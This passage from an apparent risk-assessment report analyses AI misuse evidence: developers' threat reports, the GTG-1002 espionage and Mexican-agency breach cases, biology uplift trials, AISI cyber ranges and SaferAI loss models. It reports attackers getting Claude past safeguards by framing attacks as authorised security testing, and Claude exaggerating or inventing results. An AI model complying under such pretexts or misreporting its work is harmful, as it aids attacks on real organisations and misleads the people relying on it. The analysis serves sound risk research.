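Anthropic's confidence about attackers' identities varies from case to case. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) notes that the US government had already linked Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Similar methods are weaker evidence of identity than they used to be, because AI makes it easier for one group to copy another's. An assessor could reasonably record high confidence in what GTG-20006 did and lower confidence in who ordered it. To protect their networks, the hotel suppliers need to know what the group did, while a government considering sanctions needs to know who ordered it.

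Outsiders can learn much less from the biological cases. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* describes five cases of scientists using Claude in ways that could support weapons development. Anthropic withheld the scientists' institutions, countries and techniques, and the agents they studied. The cases show that the relevant actor can be a trained researcher, whereas many capability thresholds concern people with basic training. Intent is hard to infer from these cases, because work that could support a weapon may also have a peaceful purpose.

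### What OpenAI and Google add

OpenAI's October 2026 report on propaganda shows how far attackers' claims can differ from their results. A Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI gave the operation the second-highest rating on a scale of impact, and that it was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. OpenAI based the rating on public comments by politicians in several countries.

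The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and they asked it to find events they could take credit for. OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work. An analyst who trusted the internal reports would overstate both the operation's success and AI's role in it.

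The volume of output is just as poor a measure of harm. Anthropic describes a French advertising company that published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, most of which drew little visible response. A radio station in the Central African Republic reached a wider audience because it was already broadcasting.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Google's Gemini models, the group's own research, and the work of Mandiant, Google's security firm. Because Mandiant investigates break-ins for the victims, it can find an attack whichever model the attacker used. In one case, an attacker used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours.

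Even so, Google wrote in September 2026 that it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic described operations that ran for hours or days with minimal human input. Anthropic found that people still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to profit, so the two statements are compatible if "fully autonomous" includes choosing the victim.

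By November, Google had found a tool that analysed and exploited flaws without a human, and had linked it to activity against French websites. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes the group's chief analyst, John Hultquist, as saying attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, but faster and at greater scale. His account is consistent with CISA's alert of the same month.

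### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

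The operators chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude one small task at a time. They told Claude it was working for a security company on a legitimate test. Claude then looked for weaknesses, tried to exploit them and sorted the stolen data, while people approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic also found that Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

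The 80% to 90% figure is the share of the work that AI did. It does not show how much less successful the attacks would have been without AI, because a state-backed group could have assigned more people. The uplift from the same automation depends on the actor, and a criminal with no staff might be unable to carry out the attack without it.

Critics questioned the evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Without them, outsiders could not search for the group or check the attribution. Beaumont also said that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic first said that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then had to correct this to thousands of requests,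 often several per second.

Anthropic had written that it notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who may have received details that the public did not. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for several groups, which largely answers Beaumont's complaint for those cases but leaves GTG-1002 as hard to check as before. Indicators also go out of date faster now. GTG-20006 used AI agents to rebuild its malicious software whenever a security product recognised it, so a published description of one version would soon have failed to detect new attacks, though it would still have helped past victims discover that the group had been in their systems.

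### The breach of Mexican government agencies

The public account of the Mexican case came from outside the AI company. Gambit Security, an Israeli firm, studied records of the attacker's conversations with Claude, and Bloomberg reported its findings in February 2026. For about a month starting in December 2025, an unknown person used Claude to find and exploit weaknesses in the networks of federal and local agencies, and took about 150 gigabytes of data. Gambit listed the federal tax authority and the national electoral institute among the victims.

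Claude warned the attacker that the requests looked malicious, but it complied after the attacker persisted and described the work as an authorised search for flaws. The attacker also asked ChatGPT for help. OpenAI said its models had refused requests that broke its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both banned accounts.

Anthropic was responsible for fixing the safeguard weakness that let Claude continue, and the agencies were responsible for repairing the vulnerabilities in their systems, of which Gambit counted at least 20.

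The size of the harm is in dispute. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied its systems had been breached. Gambit's figure of 195 million taxpayer records is larger than Mexico's population of roughly 130 million, so it cannot be a count of living taxpayers. An assessor could record "large-scale theft of government data" with fair confidence, but should list the number of people affected as unknown until the agencies or an independent investigator establishes it.

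Nobody established who the attacker was, either. A prosecutor could do very little with the case, but it still supports a specification because the agencies can repair their systems without knowing who attacked them.

### What happens when analysts count cases

Single cases cannot show which kinds of misuse are common, so some analysts have assembled larger collections. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts recorded in 20 countries. Rodriguez and colleagues derived seven typical kinds of attack from these attempts, including phishing, malicious software and floods of traffic that make a service unavailable. For each kind, they looked for the steps that require the most resources from attackers and used these to design a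 test of 50 tasks for AI models.

The classes suit that purpose, because a developer needs to know which steps a model might make easier. But they give little information about actors or targets. A teenager who writes malicious software to annoy a classmate and a gang that writes it to extort six hospitals would fall into the same class. Real operations also combine classes, as when a deceptive message delivers malicious software. The 12,000 are attempts that Google noticed, so the count does not show how many did damage.

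Anthropic has published a smaller collection, with more about each user, covering 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malicious software. That percentage does not necessarily hold for all attackers who use AI, because Anthropic's safeguards may recognise malicious software more easily than a polite email written to deceive a hospital receptionist.

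Counts of AI-enabled attacks can be badly misleading. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, examined 2,800 ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. It attributed about 80% of the attacks to AI, but the researchers had counted attacks by groups that they believed used AI, whether or not AI had played any part in the attack itself.

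Suppose ten groups each carry out 100 attacks, and eight of the groups have at some time used a chatbot to translate a ransom note. This method would count 800 of the 1,000 attacks as AI-driven, even if all 1,000 would have happened without the chatbot. In ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’*, Hultquist is willing to assume that every attacker now uses AI in some way. If he is right, the method would count every attack as AI-driven.

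In the autumn of 2025, Beaumont and other security researchers objected that the paper named almost every major ransomware group as a user of AI without evidence, and that it included Emotet, malware from years before the current AI tools. MIT took the paper off its website and announced that the authors were revising it. The withdrawal leaves AI's true share unknown, and does not show that it was small. A more useful study would estimate how many attacks AI made possible, cheaper or more damaging.

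### Who is missing from the record

A developer knows only about the misuse it detects among its own users. Suppose 1,000 amateur criminals and 100 state-backed groups misuse a model, and the developer detects 60% of the criminals but only 5% of the state groups, which are more careful. If it bans everyone it detects, it bans 600 criminals and five state groups, so state groups make up less than 1% of the bans even though they are 9% of the misusers.

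The choice of which cases to publish can then reverse the error. If the developer writes about all five state groups and the five most striking criminals, half of its published cases involve states. Anthropic acknowledges this selection, describing its 2026 cases as notable and novel, not typical. A reader could therefore underestimate state activity from a table of banned accounts and overestimate it from the case studies. Correcting for either bias requires knowing the detection rates, which the developer cannot calculate because it does not know whom it missed.

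Many attackers also divide their work among several tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that an operation may use different models at different stages, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. If a group plans an attack with one company's model and writes the software with another's, each company may see only requests that look harmless. Companies can reduce this problem by sharing what they find, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they do in some cases.

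The largest gap in developers' records of misuse is open-weight models, which developers cannot monitor. ITPro reports that a group linked to China attacked US medical facilities while running its own copy of a model on cloud computers it had broken into. Google's analysts identified this case, but the model's developer had no way to see it. Attackers who worry most about detection have the strongest reason to run their own copy, so developers' records probably contain the least information about them.

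Reports of misuse also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers were mostly adding AI to methods they already had. Within a year, Anthropic reported attackers who had built whole operations around AI agents. Assessors who use such reports should state when the attacks took place as well as when the report was published.

### The NCSC's ratings by type of actor

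Government analysts can combine developers' reports with intelligence that companies do not have. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), rated how much AI would help three types of attacker by 2025. Some of the ratings were:

| Type of actor | Deceptive messages and passwords | Malicious software and other tools | Moving through a network |
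|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised criminals | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Less-skilled criminals, hackers for hire and activists | Significant uplift, from a low base | Moderate uplift, from a low base | No uplift |

A single rating for "malicious actors" would have hidden these differences. An activist who improves a great deal "from a low base" may still be less dangerous than a state that improves slightly. The extortion group in the hospital scenario belongs in the middle row. On these ratings, a hospital would have done better to train staff to recognise deceptive messages than to prepare for much better malicious software.

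The NCSC's ratings are now out of date. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, two espionage groups used AI to move from machine to machine inside victims' networks, the activity in which the NCSC had expected AI to help least. The forecast may have been right for its period, but an assessment that reused it in 2026 would understate the risk.

The NCSC expresses likelihood in words with fixed numerical meanings. In 2024 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, which means a probability of about 95% or more. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), it judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027. That means a probability of 25% to 35%, which is too high to treat such attacks as practically impossible.

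### Learning about a catastrophe that has not happened

None of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned caused a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence of safety. If an outcome occurs in none of *n* independent, representative cases, we can be 95% confident that its probability per case is below roughly 3/*n*. For 832 accounts, that limit is about 0.36%. If 10,000 similar accounts misused AI next year, a probability just under that limit would mean about 36 catastrophes on average. The real limit is even less certain, because the accounts are not a random sample and Anthropic cut off their access.

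Threat reports are much better at refuting claims that something is impossible. One well-documented case of an activist breaking into a dozen organisations alone disproves the claim that only teams can do it. Similarly, the theft from 200 customers of one supplier should raise an assessor's estimate of the chance that criminals could reach many hospitals through a supplier in the hospital scenario. Suppose the assessor had given criminals a 10% chance of reaching 200 hospitals this way, a 20% chance of then shutting them down for two weeks, and a 30% chance that the shutdown would kill more than 1,000 people. The probability of the whole path was then 0.6%. If the new evidence raises the first figure to 30%, the total rises to 1.8%.

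The assessor should leave the other two figures unchanged, because data theft is weak evidence of whether hospitals can work offline or how many patients would die if they could not. A hospital rehearsal would be better evidence for both. The assessor should also ask whether the thieves in the report had the same goal as the attackers in the scenario. People who steal data for ransom may stop well before they endanger patients, and a group that wanted to kill might not appear in a developer's records until it tried.

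## Which attacker and which target an experiment stands for

Developers' records cover only people who have already attempted misuse. Researchers can run experiments earlier, even before a model's release, with volunteers in place of attackers and simulated networks in place of victims. The hours volunteers get stand for an attacker's patience, and the computing budget stands for the attacker's money. Whoever designs an experiment therefore chooses an actor and a target, even if the published report names neither.

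Zhang divides misuse tests into three kinds. In automated assessments, a model answers questions or completes tasks without a human attacker. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker, and the results depend heavily on who they are and what equipment they have. In human uplift trials, researchers compare people who have a model with people who don't. These trials measure the improvement over a baseline most directly, but only for people like the participants.

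### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Three of these formed a core sequence that resembles making a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

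Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), although chance could explain that gap. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. For the core sequence, the same model gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the 6.6% baseline, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of 4.6% to 15.5%.

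So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The 77 forecasters and experts surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* had expected much more success, with median predictions of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial is good evidence against an effect as large as they predicted, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

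The participants in this trial stand for an attacker who is a patient beginner working alone. About four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they fit Anthropic's phrase "basic technical backgrounds" fairly well. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and every material, which is more than a real beginner could expect. Other conditions were harsher, since participants couldn't ask a friend for help or study the tasks at home, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

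One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), adds that people may need longer to learn to use AI well, and that outsiders may take months to build useful tools around a new model. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it ran.

### A desk study with a much larger effect

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, seems at first to contradict this result. (This is not the Zhang who wrote the taxonomy.) The researchers, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, worked on longer problems.

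With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The study reports this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The 1.42 in the laboratory trial is a ratio of probabilities, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Both results can be true because a correct answer completes a desk task, while a laboratory participant still has to keep cells alive. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Mistakes by the models also have worse consequences in the laboratory. In the DNA task, the AI group submitted its first request for materials sooner, but asked for the right ones no more often. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical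 work.

One of the eight task sets supports this reading. In a long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, and people without AI scored 58% while people with AI scored 53%. They think this removed most of AI's advantage, which was finding the paper. They also report that they accidentally left out part of the instructions and that some models refused to help, so the exercise is weak evidence. If their explanation is right, an attacker who already has the right paper would gain less from AI than one who has to search for it.

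The desk study therefore describes somebody who needs an analysis or a plan and can leave the laboratory work to another person. A group with a skilled technician but no planner would be closer to this case than to the beginner in Hong and colleagues' study. The laboratory trial is the better guide to a lone novice, who needs both kinds of skill. Neither study included a target or measured whether a population would detect an outbreak or how many people would fall ill, so the results can help specify the threat actor and the uplift, but not the vulnerability or the harm.

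Two other findings suggest the desk study could understate what a determined attacker would achieve. On many tasks, the models alone scored higher than the novices using them, so an attacker who trusted the models more might have done better. And 89.6% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

### A trial with 2026 models

Newer models have had much less testing with people. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education beyond undergraduate level. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, the company's new open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3, a competing one. An expert scored the plans, and the trial involved no laboratory work.

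The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't establish this because nobody in it worked without a model, but it does suggest that most people of this kind would make essentially no progress in five hours with either one. The participant who scored 56 matters more than the low median. If one novice in ten could get that far, a developer whose model thousands of people will download should worry about those few. With ten participants, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

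The company used the trial to test whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from open-weight models that people can already download, so Kimi K3 is a sensible comparison. But if Beam's users scored lower partly because Beam refused more requests, that part of the difference would disappear for an attacker who removed the refusals, which anyone with the weights can try to do.

The same report shows that a model's knowledge is a poor guide to how well its users perform. Beam scored 61% on written questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, the highest of 13 models and about twice the reference score for human experts, but nine of the ten novices who used it scored zero. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models, and the results of those trials would be more comparable with the 2025 trial.

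### A simulated company network

In most cyber tests, the model attacks by itself. The simplest are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a deliberately weak system and find a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute has a set of these at several levels of difficulty, and reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

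A real intruder has to get past many obstacles in a row, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company network. The attacker has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them all.

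| Model | Runs that completed all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first results | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |

The first two rows come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The third is less certain because it comes from ThreatCluster's *AI Models Achieve Breakthroughs in Autonomous Cybersecurity Tasks*, a summary of press coverage. All the counts are small. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even if the true rate had not changed, two sets of ten runs with nine successes in total would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time.

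The 20-hour estimate helps identify which actor gains most from AI. RAND's OC2 operation has one professional and several weeks, so it could probably complete a similar network without AI. The ten-person extortion group would save one member half a week's work. An amateur who could never have finished without AI would gain a new ability. The same completion rate therefore implies very different amounts of uplift for different attackers, and AISI's test cannot measure any of them because it has no human participants.

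It also leaves out attackers who work alongside a model. The blog post *Security Jujitsu* reports that the researchers who introduced the range considered teams of humans and AI "the most operationally relevant threat model". The same post reports that Opus 4.6 reached 22 steps in its best run and 11 in its worst. A skilled operator might have rescued the worst run with one correction.

The range also has the wrong final objective for an attack on the six regional hospitals. A model completes it by stealing data rather than shutting down patient care, and the range includes no patients or backup procedures.

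### When defenders respond

AISI's ranges have no active defenders and lack the defensive tools that many companies use. Suppose a security team had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder and shutting them out at each of the 32 steps. The intruder would get through all 32 unnoticed about 19% of the time (0.95^32), and a completion rate of 30% would fall to about 6%. This calculation is unrealistic because some steps are easier to notice than others. An attacker who knew that someone was watching would choose quieter steps and probably work more slowly.

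Defenders can also make a second attempt on the same network less likely to succeed. In a range, a failed run uses up only computing time, and ten independent runs with a 30% chance of success each give a 97% chance of at least one success. After a failed break-in on a real network, the security team can change passwords and close the route the attacker used. But the attacker can move on to another victim. At a 6% chance of success per attempt, a group that tried 200 similar hospitals would still break into about 12. Good monitoring in one hospital therefore protects that hospital more than it protects the country's hospitals as a whole.

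A network without defenders is still a fair model of some targets. At the first organisation in CISA's simulated attacks, the security team never detected the intruders, and the small water utility with one technician would have nobody watching at night. But applying the range's completion rate to a well-monitored bank would be a mistake.

Some real targets may be easier to attack than a cyber range. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model saving time and money by using the progress a different model had already made against the same system. A hospital that has only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in could be similarly exposed. RAND recommends that testers add active defenders to their environments. Testers could also include a target that someone has attacked before.

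### How much computing the attacker can afford

Larger token budgets also raise scores in The Last Ones, where performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, the largest budget AISI tried. A completion rate is therefore incomplete without the token budget used to achieve it.

These budgets are small for an attacker. At the price of $3 per million tokens that Zhang gives for an open-weight model, 100 million tokens cost $300 if all are output, which is within the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest level, OC1. At ten times that price, a run would cost $3,000, which an OC2 attacker could pay, and an OC3 group with $1 million could afford over 300 runs. The range thus represents an attacker with very little money facing a target with very little protection. These two simplifications bias the result in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

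The budget also affects claims about trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task that leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which would cost $7.50 at the same price. Because the limit is fixed, the estimate is useful for comparing successive models, but it probably understates what a funded attacker could do.

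### Do cyber tests measure the right thing?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in 2025 that tests of cyber ability miss real-world risk, which also depends on whether attackers would adopt the model and how much extra damage it would let them do. A gang that already breaks into hospitals with stolen passwords has little reason to pay for a tool that finds obscure flaws, however well it performs in tests.

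The best reply is that evidence of adoption appears only after attackers have the model, when the developer of an open-weight model can no longer take it back. A developer can run a range before release and repeat it for every model to track which abilities are emerging. Attackers have since adopted some of the abilities that ranges test, as the espionage cases in Anthropic's 2026 report show.

This reply justifies running the tests, but an assessor still has to find evidence about adoption and impact elsewhere.

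### Why a failed test cannot clear every actor

In February 2026, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs". None of the experiments described here could have settled that question. Hong and colleagues studied beginners for eight weeks, whereas a state programme employs trained scientists, has its own laboratories and can work for years.

An assessor also cannot estimate how much experts would gain from a model by scaling the novice result up or down. Experts may gain more than novices because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, or less because they already know much of what the model could tell them. Only a trial with experts could show which effect is stronger. Such a trial is difficult because experts are hard to recruit and, as METR points out, success in original research is hard to define.

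Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in AISI's cyber range and never finished all of them. That result would be a failure for an amateur with no other help, but a state's hacking unit could save time by using the model for the first half and having its own staff complete the rest.

What a failed test shows also depends on where the model got stuck. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete a second AISI range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure was no evidence that it would struggle with the control equipment. An insider, or a criminal who had bought access, might have started past that point. ThreatCluster reports that by May the model had completed the range in three of ten attempts.

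A negative result is useful if it puts an upper limit on the effect. Hong and colleagues' results indicate that mid-2025 models probably did not raise a beginner's success on a typical laboratory task by more than about 2.6 times. A developer can use that limit for a threshold about beginners.

### What a test report should state

Most of the misreadings described above would be harder to make if every test report gave the following details:

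- **The attacker:** whom the participants, or the model working alone, stand for, including their training and their skill with AI. Zhang's six attributes would serve.
- **Free help:** anything the testers supplied that a real attacker would have to obtain, such as a laboratory, a key paper or a first foothold in the network.
- **The model:** its version and date, and which safeguards were on.
- **Resources:** hours, tokens, number of attempts and the approximate cost to an attacker.
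- **The comparison:** whether the control group had the internet, another model or nothing. Reflection AI's entry would read "another model", which would have warned readers about its claim on uplift.
- **The target:** what it represents, how well it is defended, whether anybody was watching and whether the testers reset it between attempts.
- **The end point:** how far short of real harm the test stopped, for example at a written plan or a stolen file.
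- **The limits:** the largest effect that the test could have missed, and which more capable attackers it did not cover.

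## Scenario models and expert estimates

Tests on cyber ranges end with a stolen file, and the biology trials ended with a written plan or a harmless virus. To judge how much damage could follow, an assessor has to estimate how many attackers would use the AI, how often they would try, and how much harm each success would do. SaferAI, the organisation that rated developers' frameworks, published a method for making these estimates in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the general steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

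### From 560 combinations to nine

SaferAI's method begins by listing five kinds of actor, taken from RAND's operational capacity (OC) levels; 16 target sectors, from the US government's list; and seven attack vectors, from the Google DeepMind study of real attempts. Taking one entry from each list gives 560 combinations (5 × 16 × 7).

Building a single model can take experts a month of part-time work, so SaferAI had to choose which scenarios to model. Its researchers, advised by four cybersecurity specialists, grouped the sectors into four types of target, redefined the attacks as whole operations and applied four filters, which left nine scenarios. The last column gives the models' later estimates of how AI at its October 2025 level would change yearly losses.

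| Actor | Target | Attack | Estimated change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceptive messages and payment fraud | Rise (the largest) |
| OC2 | Same | Data theft and extortion | Rise |
| OC2 | Same | Theft and sale of access | Rise |
| OC3 | Same | Flooding a service with traffic | Rise |
| OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware | Rise |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware | Fall |
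| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage | Rise |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage | Rise |
| OC5 | Defence, government and communications | Espionage | Fall |

The first filter favours attacks that have often happened before. These precedents provide some data for the estimates, but the filter tends to remove new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles with a self-spreading program. Murray and colleagues accept this bias because they expect such new attacks to be a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That is reasonable for an insurer estimating next year's ordinary losses, but much less so for a catastrophic-risk assessment. No known cyberattack has killed more than 1,000 people, so an assessor who insisted on precedents would have no scenario left that met the UK's threshold for deaths.

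Dropping the filter alone would not fix this. The method measures AI's effect against a baseline, and an attack that nobody attempts has a baseline of zero, which stays zero even if AI triples the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking a uranium-processing plant, and acknowledge that someone would have to estimate the number of attackers and attempts from scratch.

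The second filter removes unrealistic pairings, such as OC1 amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. But that judgement assumes amateurs without AI, and one purpose of a risk model is to estimate whether AI changes it. The judgement also depends on the target. An amateur has little chance against a large water utility, but might well get into a small one whose only technician shares a password with a contractor.

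The third filter keeps only scenarios in which SaferAI expected AI to help attackers noticeably. This saves effort, but the later finding of uplift in seven of nine scenarios therefore cannot show how common uplift is among cyberattacks in general.

Finally, SaferAI removed near-duplicates. Hospitals and banks are in the same target group because criminals attack both for money. The models also measure all harm in US dollars, so the ten deaths in the hospital specification would not count unless someone assigned them a dollar value. None of the nine scenarios covers transport or emergency services, which make up one of the four target types.

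### How modest changes multiply

Each model has four main factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Their product is the expected yearly loss. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 37% |
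| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 37% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.2 million | 1.1 | 9% |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $59.4 million | 2.97 | 100% |

The expected loss almost triples, although no factor grows by more than half. The marginal risk is $39.4 million a year. A test that measured only the chance of success would show only a 50% increase.

The last column divides up the increase using SaferAI's method, which compares the logarithms of the factors' ratios because the factors multiply. The share for attackers is therefore log 1.2 ÷ log 2.97, or 17%. The shares help a defender choose a response. Blocking automated traffic might help most if most of the increase came from extra attempts, while better backups would be a more promising start if it came from damage per success.

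Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four figures in the "with AI" column were 20% too high, the true loss would be about $28.6 million (59.4 ÷ 1.2⁴). The marginal risk would then be $8.6 million, less than a quarter of the original estimate.

SaferAI broke the chance of a successful attack into steps taken from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE, and assumed that an attacker must complete every step included in a scenario. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of success, the attack has a 3.1% chance. Raising each step's chance to 55% raises the attack's chance to 5.0%, an increase of about 60%. Experts estimate each step's chance assuming the previous step has succeeded, which avoids some of the errors that come from treating steps as independent.

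Dividing an attack into narrow steps makes each step easier for experts to estimate and easier to match to a test of AI. But a detailed model includes only the methods someone has listed, while an expert asked whether a state could get into a network can also allow for unlisted ones. Murray and colleagues set to zero the term that would normally represent unlisted methods, so their estimates lack the kind of reserve that the hospitals' assessor kept for unlisted attacks.

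The models also hold the number of attackers fixed, although a higher chance of success would probably attract more. If the number of attackers in the example rose from 60 to 90, the yearly loss would be $89.1 million. The models leave out defenders' responses too. If defenders used AI to push the chance of success back down to 2%, 60 attackers would cause a yearly loss of $39.6 million. SaferAI left out defensive improvements because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

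### Setting the baseline

In the baseline, attackers have no AI, or none that helps them. SaferAI estimated it from police and government figures, security companies' reports and past cases, mostly from the two or three years before AI use became widespread among attackers. An expert reviewed each model. To test whether such reviews catch errors, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and one model.

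The underlying data are poor. Attackers publicise their successes but seldom mention their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they detect. Suppose police know of 200 attempted attacks, ten of which succeeded, but another 300 failed unnoticed. The apparent success rate is 5% and the true rate is 2%. The estimated yearly loss would still be correct if the assessor used the same count of attempts throughout, because 200 × 5% and 500 × 2% both give ten successes, but it would be wrong if the assessor took the success rate from one source and the number of attempts from another.

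### Linking test scores to damage

SaferAI tied the factors to two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, so that it could update its estimates whenever a better AI system appeared. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. They then asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI model could reliably complete, and to estimate each factor for attackers with full access to that model.

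Some factors are only loosely connected to the benchmarks. Neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people, although deception is central to OC1, the scenario with the largest modelled rise. "Full access" means that safeguards do not hinder the attacker. SaferAI suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past safeguards, which would lower the estimates for a well-protected model but make little difference for an open-weight one.

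Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached took part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies by OC3 groups. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make about 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a range and a stated confidence. They estimated alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then revised their figures.

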